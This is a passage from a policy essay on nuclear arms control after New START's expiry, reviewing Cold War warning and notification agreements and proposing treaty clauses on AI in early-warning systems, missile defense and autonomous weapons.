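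In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The station never went into operation.

He also accused the United States of violating the treaty by modernizing its own warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on American territory. Washington replied that the rule covered only future deployments and that both sites predated the treaty. The argument over what a radar was for resurfaced years later with the roles reversed. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reports Russian generals' complaints about a radar at Vardø in northern Norway. American and Norwegian officials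 said it only tracked space debris.

The rules on location and direction worked fairly well at Krasnoyarsk, but the exemption for space tracking gave Moscow an excuse for years. The 1988 instructions also rejected a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their technical characteristics, on the grounds that physical features observed from outside would provide "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for warning or missile defense.

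Even the purpose of a building the size of a pyramid was in doubt, so a treaty should not depend on a computer program's declared purpose. A numerical threshold for model size would not help much either, because a small model that gives a president a false warning of attack can do as much damage as a large one. The best equivalents of location and direction are physical facts about the system around the software, such as which sensors exist and whether a radar's data can reach an officer without passing through a model.

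Slow construction also helped. The Americans found the radar years late and argued about it for years more, yet it still had no military effect. They would not have had that time with a software update. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defenses.

### What the powers must tell each other

A separate set of agreements requires countries to explain events that might look like an attack. The oldest is the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever either event could create a risk of nuclear war.

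In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange messages around the clock. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the staff test the line with human contact every two hours and can send messages that no treaty requires. It argues that the centers have proved valuable but acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much they reduce risk.

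The launch-notification agreement of 31 May 1988 uses this link. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement's preamble, reproduced by FAS (1988), contains the sentence about nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen.

China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) points out that these two agreements do not cover launches by third countries. Neither would have covered the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

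| Agreement | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Report unidentified objects and signs of interference with warning systems | No expiry date, but recent use is unknown |
| Risk reduction centers, 1987 | Keep a permanent message link | Apparently operating, since launch notices use it |
| US–Soviet launch notification, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice | Operating in August |
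| China–Russia launch notification, 2009 | Give notice of launches | Operating in August |
| New START, 2010 | Report changes in forces and leave national technical means alone | Expired in February |

The evidence for the two launch agreements comes from a dispute over a Chinese missile test. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). China had warned several countries, but the State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the launch and gave too little detail.

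On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Their statement asks that each notice give the general class of missile and the launch window, area and direction (Norway's mission in Geneva, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador called the statement political and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which also describes both the 1988 and the China–Russia notification arrangements as operational.

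According to Life.ru, Russia's foreign ministry called the statement legally baseless and muddled, but added that it was not aimed at Russia, which still exchanges launch notices with Washington. That is a valuable admission from a government that refuses almost every other form of nuclear transparency. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator, told TASS that the exchange of notices needed to continue after New START. He was right about their value, but the duty to exchange them came from the 1988 agreement and did not expire with the treaty.

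The obvious gap is between the United States and China. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* suggests extending the existing launch agreements to all five recognized nuclear powers. A successor treaty could copy the 1988 text and add China. It could also require notice of large nuclear exercises, which warning software might not reliably distinguish from preparations for war. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* recommends reviving US–Russian notices of exercises and force movements.

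Automation could make launch notices more reliable by delivering each one to every warning post within seconds, so that none would get lost as Norway's did in 1995. But the software should not suppress an alarm because a launch matches a notice, since an attacker could announce a test and launch real warheads in the same window. It should show officers the match and leave the alarm on.

### Two attempts at shared warning

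Launch notices describe a country's planned launches. Under shared warning, each country also tells the other what its sensors have detected.

The first attempt at sharing warning data was prompted by fears of a software fault. Many old computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 some might read the date as 1900 and fail. To guard against false alarms or blank screens in either country's warning system, Russian and American officers monitored American launch data together over the New Year at a temporary center in Colorado Springs. The date change passed without a nuclear scare.

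It was an unusually easy case. The danger had a known date, which faults in a machine-learning model will not have. Neither government had created the danger to threaten the other, and the center needed only a few weeks on an existing American base.

Encouraged by this success, the two governments agreed in June 2000 to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It was to cost about $7 million and open in June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). The agreement, in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), shows how two rivals planned to share warning without exposing their sensors:

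- Each country would report launches of its own and the other's ballistic missiles, space launches, and third-country missiles that might cause confusion.
- A missile report would give the time and area of launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and where and when its payload would land.
- The data would be processed and, if possible, nearly immediate. Neither side would identify the sensor that had produced them.
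- Americans and Russians would work the shifts together under two heads with equal powers, who would help resolve ambiguous events.

Either country could also volunteer information about falling spacecraft, or about experiments near Earth that might disrupt warning equipment. This was a sensible addition because warning systems can raise false alarms even when nobody has launched anything.

The center never opened. The agreement entered into force the day the presidents signed it, but Article 9 postponed the question of taxes, and Article 15 barred construction until the parties had agreed who would be liable for damage. According to an old story carried by Fox News (2015), Pentagon official Philip Jamison said about a year later that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile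 warning center on hold* reported that Admiral James Ellis also blamed disputes over cost-sharing and liability.

These explanations are accurate but incomplete. The dispute lasted because the center was a low priority for both governments, which could have settled a tax bill on a $7 million project if they had badly wanted the center. The ten-year agreement expired in 2010.

The failure also ended a second agreement. In December 2000 the two countries had signed a broader memorandum on launch notices, which was to operate through the Moscow center, as the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000) explains. In October 2007 American officials offered to share warning data at centers in Moscow or near Brussels, according to a chronology from the National Academies Press. Presidents Obama and Medvedev discussed a new data center in June 2010, the Arms Control Association's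 *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense* reports. Neither idea produced a working center. A successor treaty should therefore settle taxes, liability and premises before signature, or use the risk reduction centers that already exist.

The Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger* made a more basic objection, which was that Russia might not believe American data when it mattered. Suppose a Russian commander thinks that an alarm has a 50% chance of being real. The United States would always deny a launch if it were innocent and, in this example, would also deny one nine times in ten if it were attacking. The chance that the alarm is real, after a denial, is:

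0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The commander has learned almost nothing from the denial. By contrast, suppose that Russia has a second sensor of its own, which misses one real attack in 100 and never raises a false alarm. If that sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%. Cato's preferred policy of helping Russia improve its own satellites follows from this difference.

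Shared data are more persuasive when the sender has no motive to lie. If a third country launched a rocket near Russia, American data on its path could be very helpful to Russia. In peacetime, each side could also compare the other's reports with its own data and learn how far to trust them. But neither should feed the other's reports into the model that assesses an attack, because a rival could use them to distort its assessment. The reports should be shown to people on a separate screen.

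### Four clauses for automated warning

These precedents suggest four additions to a successor treaty:

1. **False alarms.** A party that raises the readiness of any nuclear forces because of a false warning will tell the others as soon as it recognizes the mistake. It will report within 90 days whether machine-learning software contributed.
2. **Non-interference.** No party will attack or jam another's declared warning satellites, radars and communications, or tamper with their software or data, including the data used to train models.
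3. **Two kinds of sensor.** No party will raise nuclear readiness because of an automated warning unless two kinds of sensor, interpreted by separate software, support it. If one kind is unavailable, a named senior officer must decide.
4. **Exercises.** The parties will rehearse a warning software failure together every year, on computers with no connection to live systems.

The 1971 agreement does not clearly require a country to disclose its own computer errors. In June 1980 a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines, but there was no unidentified object and no sign of interference. A Soviet officer who learned of the bombers would have had good reason to want an explanation. The first clause would provide one and would cost little money.

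Limiting that clause to changes in readiness would mean that the centers don't have to handle every odd sensor reading and officers don't have to decide in the first few minutes whether AI was at fault. The later report should omit the input that caused the error, since an enemy could use it to cause another. A government could still hide a false alarm if no forces moved, but if bombers or mobile missiles did move, satellites might detect them and the other side could ask why. An attacker might send the same reassuring message as cover, so the receiving side should believe it only if it can also see the forces returning to normal.

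Non-interference would be the most valuable of the four, because a country that suddenly loses its warning system during a crisis may assume that missiles will follow. Earlier treaties offer only partial models. Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected national technical means, and New START contained a similar protection. The ABM Treaty's joint commission could also discuss unintended interference, which would be a useful procedure if a satellite were dazzled by accident. Neither treaty named warning systems, though a lawyer could argue that the rules protected infrared warning satellites because they also observe missile tests.

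A country would usually notice if its radar were bombed or its communications link jammed, though it might not know who was responsible. Cyberattacks are much harder to police. Spying on a network requires much the same access as disabling it, and a country can't prove that it has planted nothing in a rival's computers. Corrupted training data might go unnoticed for years. The clause would not end spying, and no country would sign one that tried to. It could still give leaders a reason to forbid sabotage and a clear basis for complaint if an operation came to light.

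Waiting for radar data would delay officers, so the two-sensor clause restricts only changes in readiness and lets them brief the president using satellite data alone. Its exception for a missing sensor is necessary because an enemy could otherwise destroy every satellite and leave the victim legally unable to respond. The requirement for separate software matters as much as the second sensor, since an error in shared software could produce false readings from both at once.

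Outsiders could verify only part of this rule. They can see large radars and warning satellites, so they can judge whether a country is able to comply, but they cannot see which alarm led an officer to act. China and Russia may also fear that the rule favors the United States, which has long experience of combining satellites and radars. A transition period would help a party with incomplete coverage, but the rule would then be weakest where single-sensor errors are most likely.

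Joint exercises would be the easiest to verify because both sides would attend. Officers could play fictional countries, receive a false attack warning from a model, and practice contacting one another before either side raised its readiness. They would learn how long a message takes to reach someone with authority and which phrases the other side misunderstands. The scenarios would have to be somewhat artificial because each government would worry about revealing its real procedures. The exercises would also need to run on computers separate from the live warning systems, because in 1979 exercise data entered NORAD's live system and produced a false warning of an attack. The parties could begin without a treaty, much as they did before the year 2000.

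### Warning systems that serve other purposes

The hardest objection to non-interference is that warning systems also help countries fight conventional wars and shoot down missiles. American infrared satellites alert troops to short-range missiles, and a commander in a war over Taiwan might see strong reasons to blind those satellites. A Ukrainian official defended the 2024 attacks on Russian warning radars by saying that the radars helped Russia track Ukrainian drones and missiles. Outside specialists doubted this, but a country at war will act on its own assessment.

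The history of Thule and Fylingdales also supports the objection. In 1988 American diplomats were instructed to say that neither radar could serve as a missile defense radar. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States upgraded both to support its missile defenses. Russia would find it hard to accept permanent immunity for a site that might help stop its missiles, and American missile defense plans make this even harder.

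A treaty could protect only those warning systems whose owners accept limits on them. The ABM Treaty made warning radars tolerable by keeping them in places where they were less useful for missile defense. A modern version could protect radars that do not guide interceptors and have no conventional command post on site. Inspectors could check for a command post but would struggle to check where a radar's data went. The United States would also have to leave some of its most important radars unprotected or give up one of their functions, and it would probably do neither.

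A narrower promise has better prospects. Each party could declare a short list of the satellites, radars and command links on which its nuclear warning depends, and the others would agree not to interfere with them in peacetime or a crisis, even if those systems also had other uses. Each government would give up some military advantage, but its opponent would be less likely to mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one, which would benefit both sides.

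The promise might not survive a major war, but the list could still be useful inside each military. Planners could mark the declared sites as targets that only the head of government may approve, and remove them from any software-generated target list. Other countries could not verify those instructions, but a government would have its own reasons to keep them. No leader would want a targeting program to blind a nuclear-armed enemy by misclassifying a warning radar as ordinary air defense.

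## Who would negotiate, and what each side would want

Even a short list of protected radars would require negotiation, and the three governments disagree about who should take part. The United States insists on including China, China declines to join, and Russia wants Britain and France included.

### What the three governments ask for

The United States gave its fullest statement the day after New START expired, when DiNanno called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward" (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). He complained that New START had limited nearly all of America's deployed nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's. He wants a new agreement to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and China's arsenal, which he expects to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Two days earlier, Secretary of State Marco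 Rubio had said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

DiNanno also listed what the United States could do now that the treaty was gone, such as expanding its existing forces and fielding new theater-range nuclear weapons. He named no American concession and did not mention missile defense, AI or warning systems.

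Trump's negotiators pursued the same two goals in his first term and failed. In June 2020, the American envoy Marshall Billingslea put Chinese flags in front of empty seats at a table in Vienna, according to *What comes after New START?*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University. Beijing called the ploy "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing". Moscow accepted a one-year freeze on all American and Russian warheads that year but rejected any system for verifying it.

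Russia's demands are more numerous and vaguer than those of the United States. In *Beyond New START*, Albertson and Sokov (2023) list missile defenses, long-range conventional weapons, weapons in space, the conventional balance in Europe, NATO forces in Eastern Europe, and British and French nuclear forces. They warn that both American and Russian demands "have hardened over time into preconditions".

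In February 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, said that Russia would join new talks if Britain and France did too, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026). Peskov took a softer position in October, telling reporters that it was for Moscow to talk to the Americans, but that the two could not leave European nuclear forces out of the conversation, RIA Novosti reported.

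A negotiator could work with Peskov's version, for example by having Britain and France promise not to enlarge their arsenals while Russia and the United States kept to a limit. Moscow also pressed to count British and French weapons in the 1980s, but then signed the INF Treaty without doing so. Britain and France have only about 500 warheads between them, against Russia's 4,300, but the Russian demand is harder to dismiss now that France plans to build more. Perry World House notes that President Emmanuel Macron announced the increase in March.

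China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, argued in February that Chinese nuclear capabilities were "of a totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia. By CISAC's figures, China has about 600 operational warheads, up from 250 in 2015, while the United States has 3,700. Past American and Russian treaties set equal limits for both countries, a principle that works badly for three. A limit of 3,700 warheads each would let China multiply its arsenal sixfold with American consent, while holding each country to its present number would mean China accepting permanent inferiority.

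Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 American weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. He called that "a hard thing to do". The cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still almost three times China's total but far fewer than Russia's. The account is Trump's alone, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese offer. If it is accurate, China would stop building in return for large enough American cuts, and the dispute is partly about how large they should be.

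Other disputes get in the way. China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to follow it up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories during quieter contacts, but three days later senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had made no such proposal.

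The last column of this table is inference. No government has made these offers.

| | Main demands | Main refusal | What it might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All Russian warheads, and China's | Limits on missile defense | Information about missile defense plans |
| Russia | Limits on missile defense; British and French forces included | Limits on short-range nuclear weapons | A declaration of how many it has |
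| China | Deep American and Russian cuts; limits on missile defense | Numerical limits at this stage | Launch notices and pledges on AI |

### What they want from military AI

The United States, China and Russia all want to use AI in their militaries. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and officials said the purpose was to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Chinese military writers call the next stage of war "intelligentized" and expect AI to be used in planning and command as well as in weapons. Russia has an immediate need for AI because Ukrainian jamming cuts the link between its drones and their pilots.

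The three countries differ more in what they fear. The United States has the best network of satellites and other sensors, so for now, software that combines sensor data threatens Russian and Chinese mobile missiles more than it threatens American submarines. That gives Russia and China, but not the United States, a reason to want limits on tracking. The United States has good reason to worry about the quality of Russian and Chinese warning software, because an error could bring missiles down on American cities.

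Status also matters to China. It would be the junior party in nuclear talks, and the numbers in any deal would make that plain. Perry World House describes China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States, and is looking for measures that Beijing might accept as a leader in the field. China has moved further on AI than on warheads. It has agreed with two American presidents that people should stay in charge of important military decisions, but has accepted no numerical limit on its arsenal.

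### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the plan Trump announced in 2025 for a missile defense covering the whole United States. It would add to the existing 44 ground-based interceptors, expand sensors and command systems, and put weapons in orbit that could destroy missiles soon after launch. CISAC puts early cost estimates at more than half a trillion dollars.

The orbiting interceptors explain why the plan is also an AI question. They would attack a missile in its boost phase, while the engine is still burning. At that point the missile is bright and relatively slow, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys. A modern solid-fueled intercontinental missile burns for only about three minutes. The time left for deciding to fire is roughly:

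decision time = burn time − detection time − interceptor's flight time

As an illustration, suppose the missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 60 seconds to detect it and establish its path, and the interceptor must travel 500 kilometers at an average of five kilometers per second, which takes 100 seconds. That leaves a person or an automated system 20 seconds to decide whether to launch the interceptor. In Blair's timeline, crews don't finish their first assessment until four minutes after launch, when the missile's engine would already have stopped.

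The Pentagon could give an officer more time to decide by buying more interceptors. If interceptors were never more than 350 kilometers from a launch, the flight would take 70 seconds and leave 50 for the decision. Each interceptor would then cover only about half the area, so the system would need roughly twice as many. The Pentagon will face constant pressure to save money by letting software decide instead. It will most likely do what navies do with Phalanx, where a commander switches on an automatic mode in a crisis and the software then decides when to fire.

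An interceptor fired by mistake might destroy a Russian rocket carrying a satellite, which would be a serious incident but would not start a nuclear war by itself. The larger danger is the software that triggers the interceptor. A program with 20 seconds to classify a launch as hostile will produce more false alarms than one with several minutes, so its conclusion should never feed into the assessment that officers give the president.

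Russia and China object to something else. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports a joint statement of May 2025 in which they accused Washington of seeking a "first strike" capability and creating "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. Their reasoning is easier to follow with a formula. The number of warheads that reach their targets in retaliation is:

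R = N × s × p

The number of warheads that reach their targets in a retaliatory strike depends on how many a country had before it was attacked, what share survives, and what share of the survivors gets past the defenses. If China has 600 warheads, a tenth survive an American first strike, and half of those get through, 30 reach their targets, which should deter anyone. If AI helps the United States find mobile launchers, so that only a twentieth of the warheads survive, and a better defense lets through only a fifth of those, the number falls to six. China would then need 3,000 warheads to get back to 30.

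The figures are invented, but the two effects do multiply, which makes these issues hard to separate. A defense that could never stop a full attack might stop the missiles that survived a strike guided by better tracking. China can respond to either improvement by building more warheads, which Washington says it most wants to avoid.

CISAC points out that today's Russian and Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm the 44 interceptors, and that the two governments worry more about future defenses. Large missile defense projects also have a poor record. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was very expensive and never produced a shield. But a treaty might last ten years or more, and a Chinese planner deciding how many silos to fill will not assume that Golden Dome will fail.

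China and Russia have not softened their joint complaint about the US Golden Dome plan. After Xi and Putin met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, they called it "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang, in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that they also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START. China made this criticism even though it refuses to join such a treaty itself.

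The obstacle for Washington is its old policy against limiting missile defense. The Pentagon's 2019 review ruled out "any limitation or constraint" on defenses needed against "rogue" states such as North Korea, and Trump has since extended the aim of missile defense to every missile threat. CISAC argues, plausibly, that he would probably have to discuss the scale, pace and interceptor types of Golden Dome to get Moscow and Beijing to the table. Limits would meet fierce resistance in Washington, but the United States might agree to share information, such as a yearly declaration of how many orbiting interceptors it has and plans to build.

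Golden Dome would also conflict with the draft rule against using autonomous weapons on another party's strategic weapons, which exempts only local defenses. The rule would prohibit an orbiting interceptor from firing automatically at a Russian missile, which is what it would be designed to do. The United States would insist on a wider exemption, and Russia and China would then ask for limits on whatever the exemption covered. Negotiators could not leave missile defense out of a treaty that regulated autonomous weapons, although they might be able to leave it out of a treaty about warheads, over Moscow's objections.

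### The Geneva conference of November 2026

While the three presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about autonomous weapons at the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts particular arms through separate protocols. The expert group that drafted the "identify, select, and engage" definition works under it, and most governments wanted to turn the group's draft into law.

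Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a legally binding protocol. The main proposal was a mandate to negotiate one by 2028. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

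Russia used that power from the start and blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded every operative part of the text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
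3. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

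States adopted the last version on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold blames both countries, but the refusals he describes in the final hours came from Russia. American diplomats had helped weaken the text earlier and did not need to veto it. He does not list China among the states that obstructed the text.

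The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The president has a point, because the group now has two more years and a document to produce. But the critics are more accurate about what was at stake, because two of the strongest military powers can still prevent that document from becoming binding.

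A deal among three powers would face the same obstacle, because Moscow and Washington would both still have to agree to it. It would only remove the need for consent from the other 125 states.

The Geneva majority, though, wants rules for weapons that armies already use every day, some of them in Ukraine. In a New START successor, a ban on AI-only launch or a promise against software sabotage of warning radars would barely restrict a general in Ukraine or the Pacific. Russia's objection to rules on ordinary autonomous weapons therefore doesn't settle how it would respond to rules on nuclear ones.

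Russia's head of delegation in Geneva reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and no drafting there could make up for that. A deal between great powers would therefore have to start with their leaders. Russia did accept a process that left the legal status of the result to be decided at the end. The same approach could get three-way talks on warning systems started, but it would also let any of the three countries drop the subject after two years without having refused anything.

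Some of the majority may now negotiate their treaty outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s to ban landmines. The United States, Russia and China did not join that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would set an international definition that the three powers had no part in writing. The definition would not bind them, but it could make a different one in their own treaty harder to defend.

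### One treaty or several

The case for putting AI into the nuclear treaty itself can be set out as an argument:

1. A nuclear treaty is meant to assure each party that it could still retaliate after an attack.
2. AI can weaken that assurance without adding a warhead to anyone's arsenal.
3. The parties can handle AI through commissions and message centers that already exist.
4. A nuclear treaty should therefore cover AI.

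The claim that AI affects the survival of nuclear forces is sound for mobile missiles and possibly, in time, for submarines, but much weaker for silos. But it applies equally to missile defense and long-range conventional missiles. If it is reason enough to include AI in the treaty, it is also reason enough to include most of Russia's list, and the treaty becomes a general settlement of the military balance. New START's negotiators avoided this by acknowledging the link between offensive and defensive weapons in the preamble and limiting only the offensive ones.

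Some would also dispute that assured retaliation is the main purpose. Albertson and Sokov call information the most valuable commodity in arms control, more valuable than limits or reductions. A government that mainly wants to know what the other side has might be content with a treaty that leaves out software, since inspectors could confirm so little about it.

Reusing existing institutions would save less work than it seems. New START's commission last met in 2021 and lost its legal basis when the treaty expired. China was never a member, and the commission's experts specialized in missiles rather than machine learning. The risk reduction centers are better candidates for reuse because they still pass messages and could already carry reports of a warning software failure.

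One of the three main objections that opponents of a single treaty raise is that warhead limits and rules on AI need different parties. The United States and Russia could agree on warhead numbers without China, at least for a while, and CISAC sees room for one more two-country treaty because China would remain far behind even with 1,000 warheads. A rule on AI in nuclear launch would be more useful if China joined, and better still if Britain, France, India and Pakistan did too. If one treaty covered both, China's refusal to discuss numbers would also block a rule on AI, the subject it has been most willing to discuss.

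This is the strongest of the three objections. A treaty with optional parts could partly answer it, but the negotiations would still be complicated.

Adding AI to the treaty could also overload the negotiations. New START ran to hundreds of pages and took a year to negotiate, even with earlier treaties to copy from. Negotiators would have no such model for AI. Suppose a package covers strategic warheads, short-range warheads, missile defense and AI, and each subject has an independent 70% chance of agreement. If the package needs agreement on all four, it has about a 24% chance of success. If the parties negotiate the subjects separately, they have over a 99% chance of reaching at least one agreement.

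The chances of agreement on different issues are not independent, and packages sometimes succeed because they allow trades. Washington has little reason to disclose its Golden Dome plans unless it gets something on Russia's short-range weapons in return. But that trade does not involve AI. A rule against AI-only launch would serve all three powers without any compensation, so they would gain little and risk a good deal by making it a bargaining chip. New START suffered in this way, and Albertson and Sokov describe it as a hostage in the wider relationship between Washington and Moscow.

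AI also changes quickly. A treaty that takes a year to negotiate, another to ratify and ten to run its course would rest on definitions written for software that no longer exists. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt AI slowly because they have to fit it into training, doctrine and routine, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that stay in flux "for years rather than months". The center adds that the standards for testing AI are partly public because much of the technology is commercial, and that a treaty could refer to those standards more easily than to a secret program.

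The reply is convincing for nuclear command, where old equipment and cautious institutions slow every change. It is less convincing for drones, because armies adopt technology much faster in war than in peacetime, and Russia and Ukraine have been revising their drones continually while fighting. The objection about speed is therefore a reason to keep battlefield weapons out of a nuclear treaty, but a poor reason to delay rules on launch and warning.

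On balance, separate agreements are better. A US–Russian treaty could limit strategic weapons and specify whether uncrewed aircraft may carry nuclear warheads, since inspectors can check that with existing methods. The rules on AI in launch and warning would go into a second agreement, which China could sign without accepting a numerical limit on its weapons. Perry World House reaches a similar view because it doubts that anyone can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear peers, and it expects more from measures that build on existing interest in AI safety.

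Russia could still obstruct separate agreements. After Shenzhen, Ryabkov said it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone, which suggests that Russia wants its issues handled together. Keeping the agreements separate makes it harder for Russia to use AI as leverage over missile defense, but Russia could still try.

### Treaty, protocol or pledge

The parties would also have to choose a legal form, such as one of two kinds of protocol. New START's protocol was a long technical part of the treaty, and the Senate approved both together. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, each protocol is a separate agreement on one kind of weapon, and a state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but can decline the rest. Separate protocols would suit AI better, because different states could join the agreement on each subject.

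| | Treaty | Separate protocol | Political pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate approval | Two-thirds of senators present | Normally two-thirds again | None |
| Updating | New ratification for matters of substance | The same, but only for one subject | A new statement |
| Disputes | Joint commission, with no judge | The same commission or its own | Diplomatic complaints |
| Withdrawal | Formal notice, three months under New START | Possible without leaving the main treaty | Immediate |

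**Senate approval** is the greatest difficulty for a treaty. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds. Among its demands, according to DiNanno, was that the administration seek a follow-on agreement on short-range nuclear weapons. No administration has obtained one, so senators would probably judge the next treaty by whether it covered those weapons.

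American law bars agreements that reduce or limit the armed forces in a militarily significant way unless they are treaties or Congress authorizes them by law, so a president can't avoid Congress by calling a limit something other than a treaty. Authorization by law takes ordinary majorities in both houses, and President Richard Nixon used it for the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers.

Rules on early warning may avoid this problem. The 1971 agreement on reporting accidents and the 1988 agreement on launch notices are legally binding, but neither limited any weapons, and presidents concluded them without a Senate vote. A duty to report false alarms could take the same form, which is quicker to conclude than a treaty that needs Senate approval and, unlike a political statement, legally binding. A promise not to interfere with declared warning sites could also take this form, though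 senators might argue that it restricts American operations and demand a say.

Being able to update a treaty matters more for software than for missiles. New START let its commission change technical provisions without a new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. A successor could put its list of automated functions or its testing standards in an annex on the same terms. The parties would soon disagree about which changes were merely technical. For example, a government that had just built its warning system around a new kind of sensor would consider adding that sensor to the list a substantive change.

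Disputes would stay unresolved under any of these forms, because no nuclear power will let a court rule on its weapons. A commission at least gives officials a place to raise complaints and requires them to attend, though they may prefer to keep a complaint open than to have it answered. Albertson and Sokov say that Russian inspectors deliberately did not use their right to inspect converted American launchers, so that Moscow could keep the issue as leverage. This is an American official's view of Russian motives. Still, a successor treaty could reduce the temptation by requiring each party to use its inspection rights before it alleges a violation.

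**Withdrawal** from a pledge is easy, and DiNanno's speech shows how such promises can end in distrust. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Yeltsin reinforced the Russian part in 1992. These were political promises with no verification. DiNanno says that the United States kept its word while Russia modernized and expanded these forces. He overstates the failure, because outside estimates put the Soviet stock well above 10,000 at the time and Russia's at under 2,000 today. But nobody could check how far Russia had complied, and 34 years later an American official cites the episode as a reason to distrust such agreements.

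A legally binding treaty offers less protection than it appears to. Russia suspended New START although the treaty had no clause on suspension. Treaties of this type also let a party leave when extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", and each party judges that for itself. Three months' notice is useful when the departing party would need years to build missiles, or when its technicians would have to rewire a launch system at every site. It gives no protection against a software update unless the departing party also promises to keep the old version running until the notice period ends.
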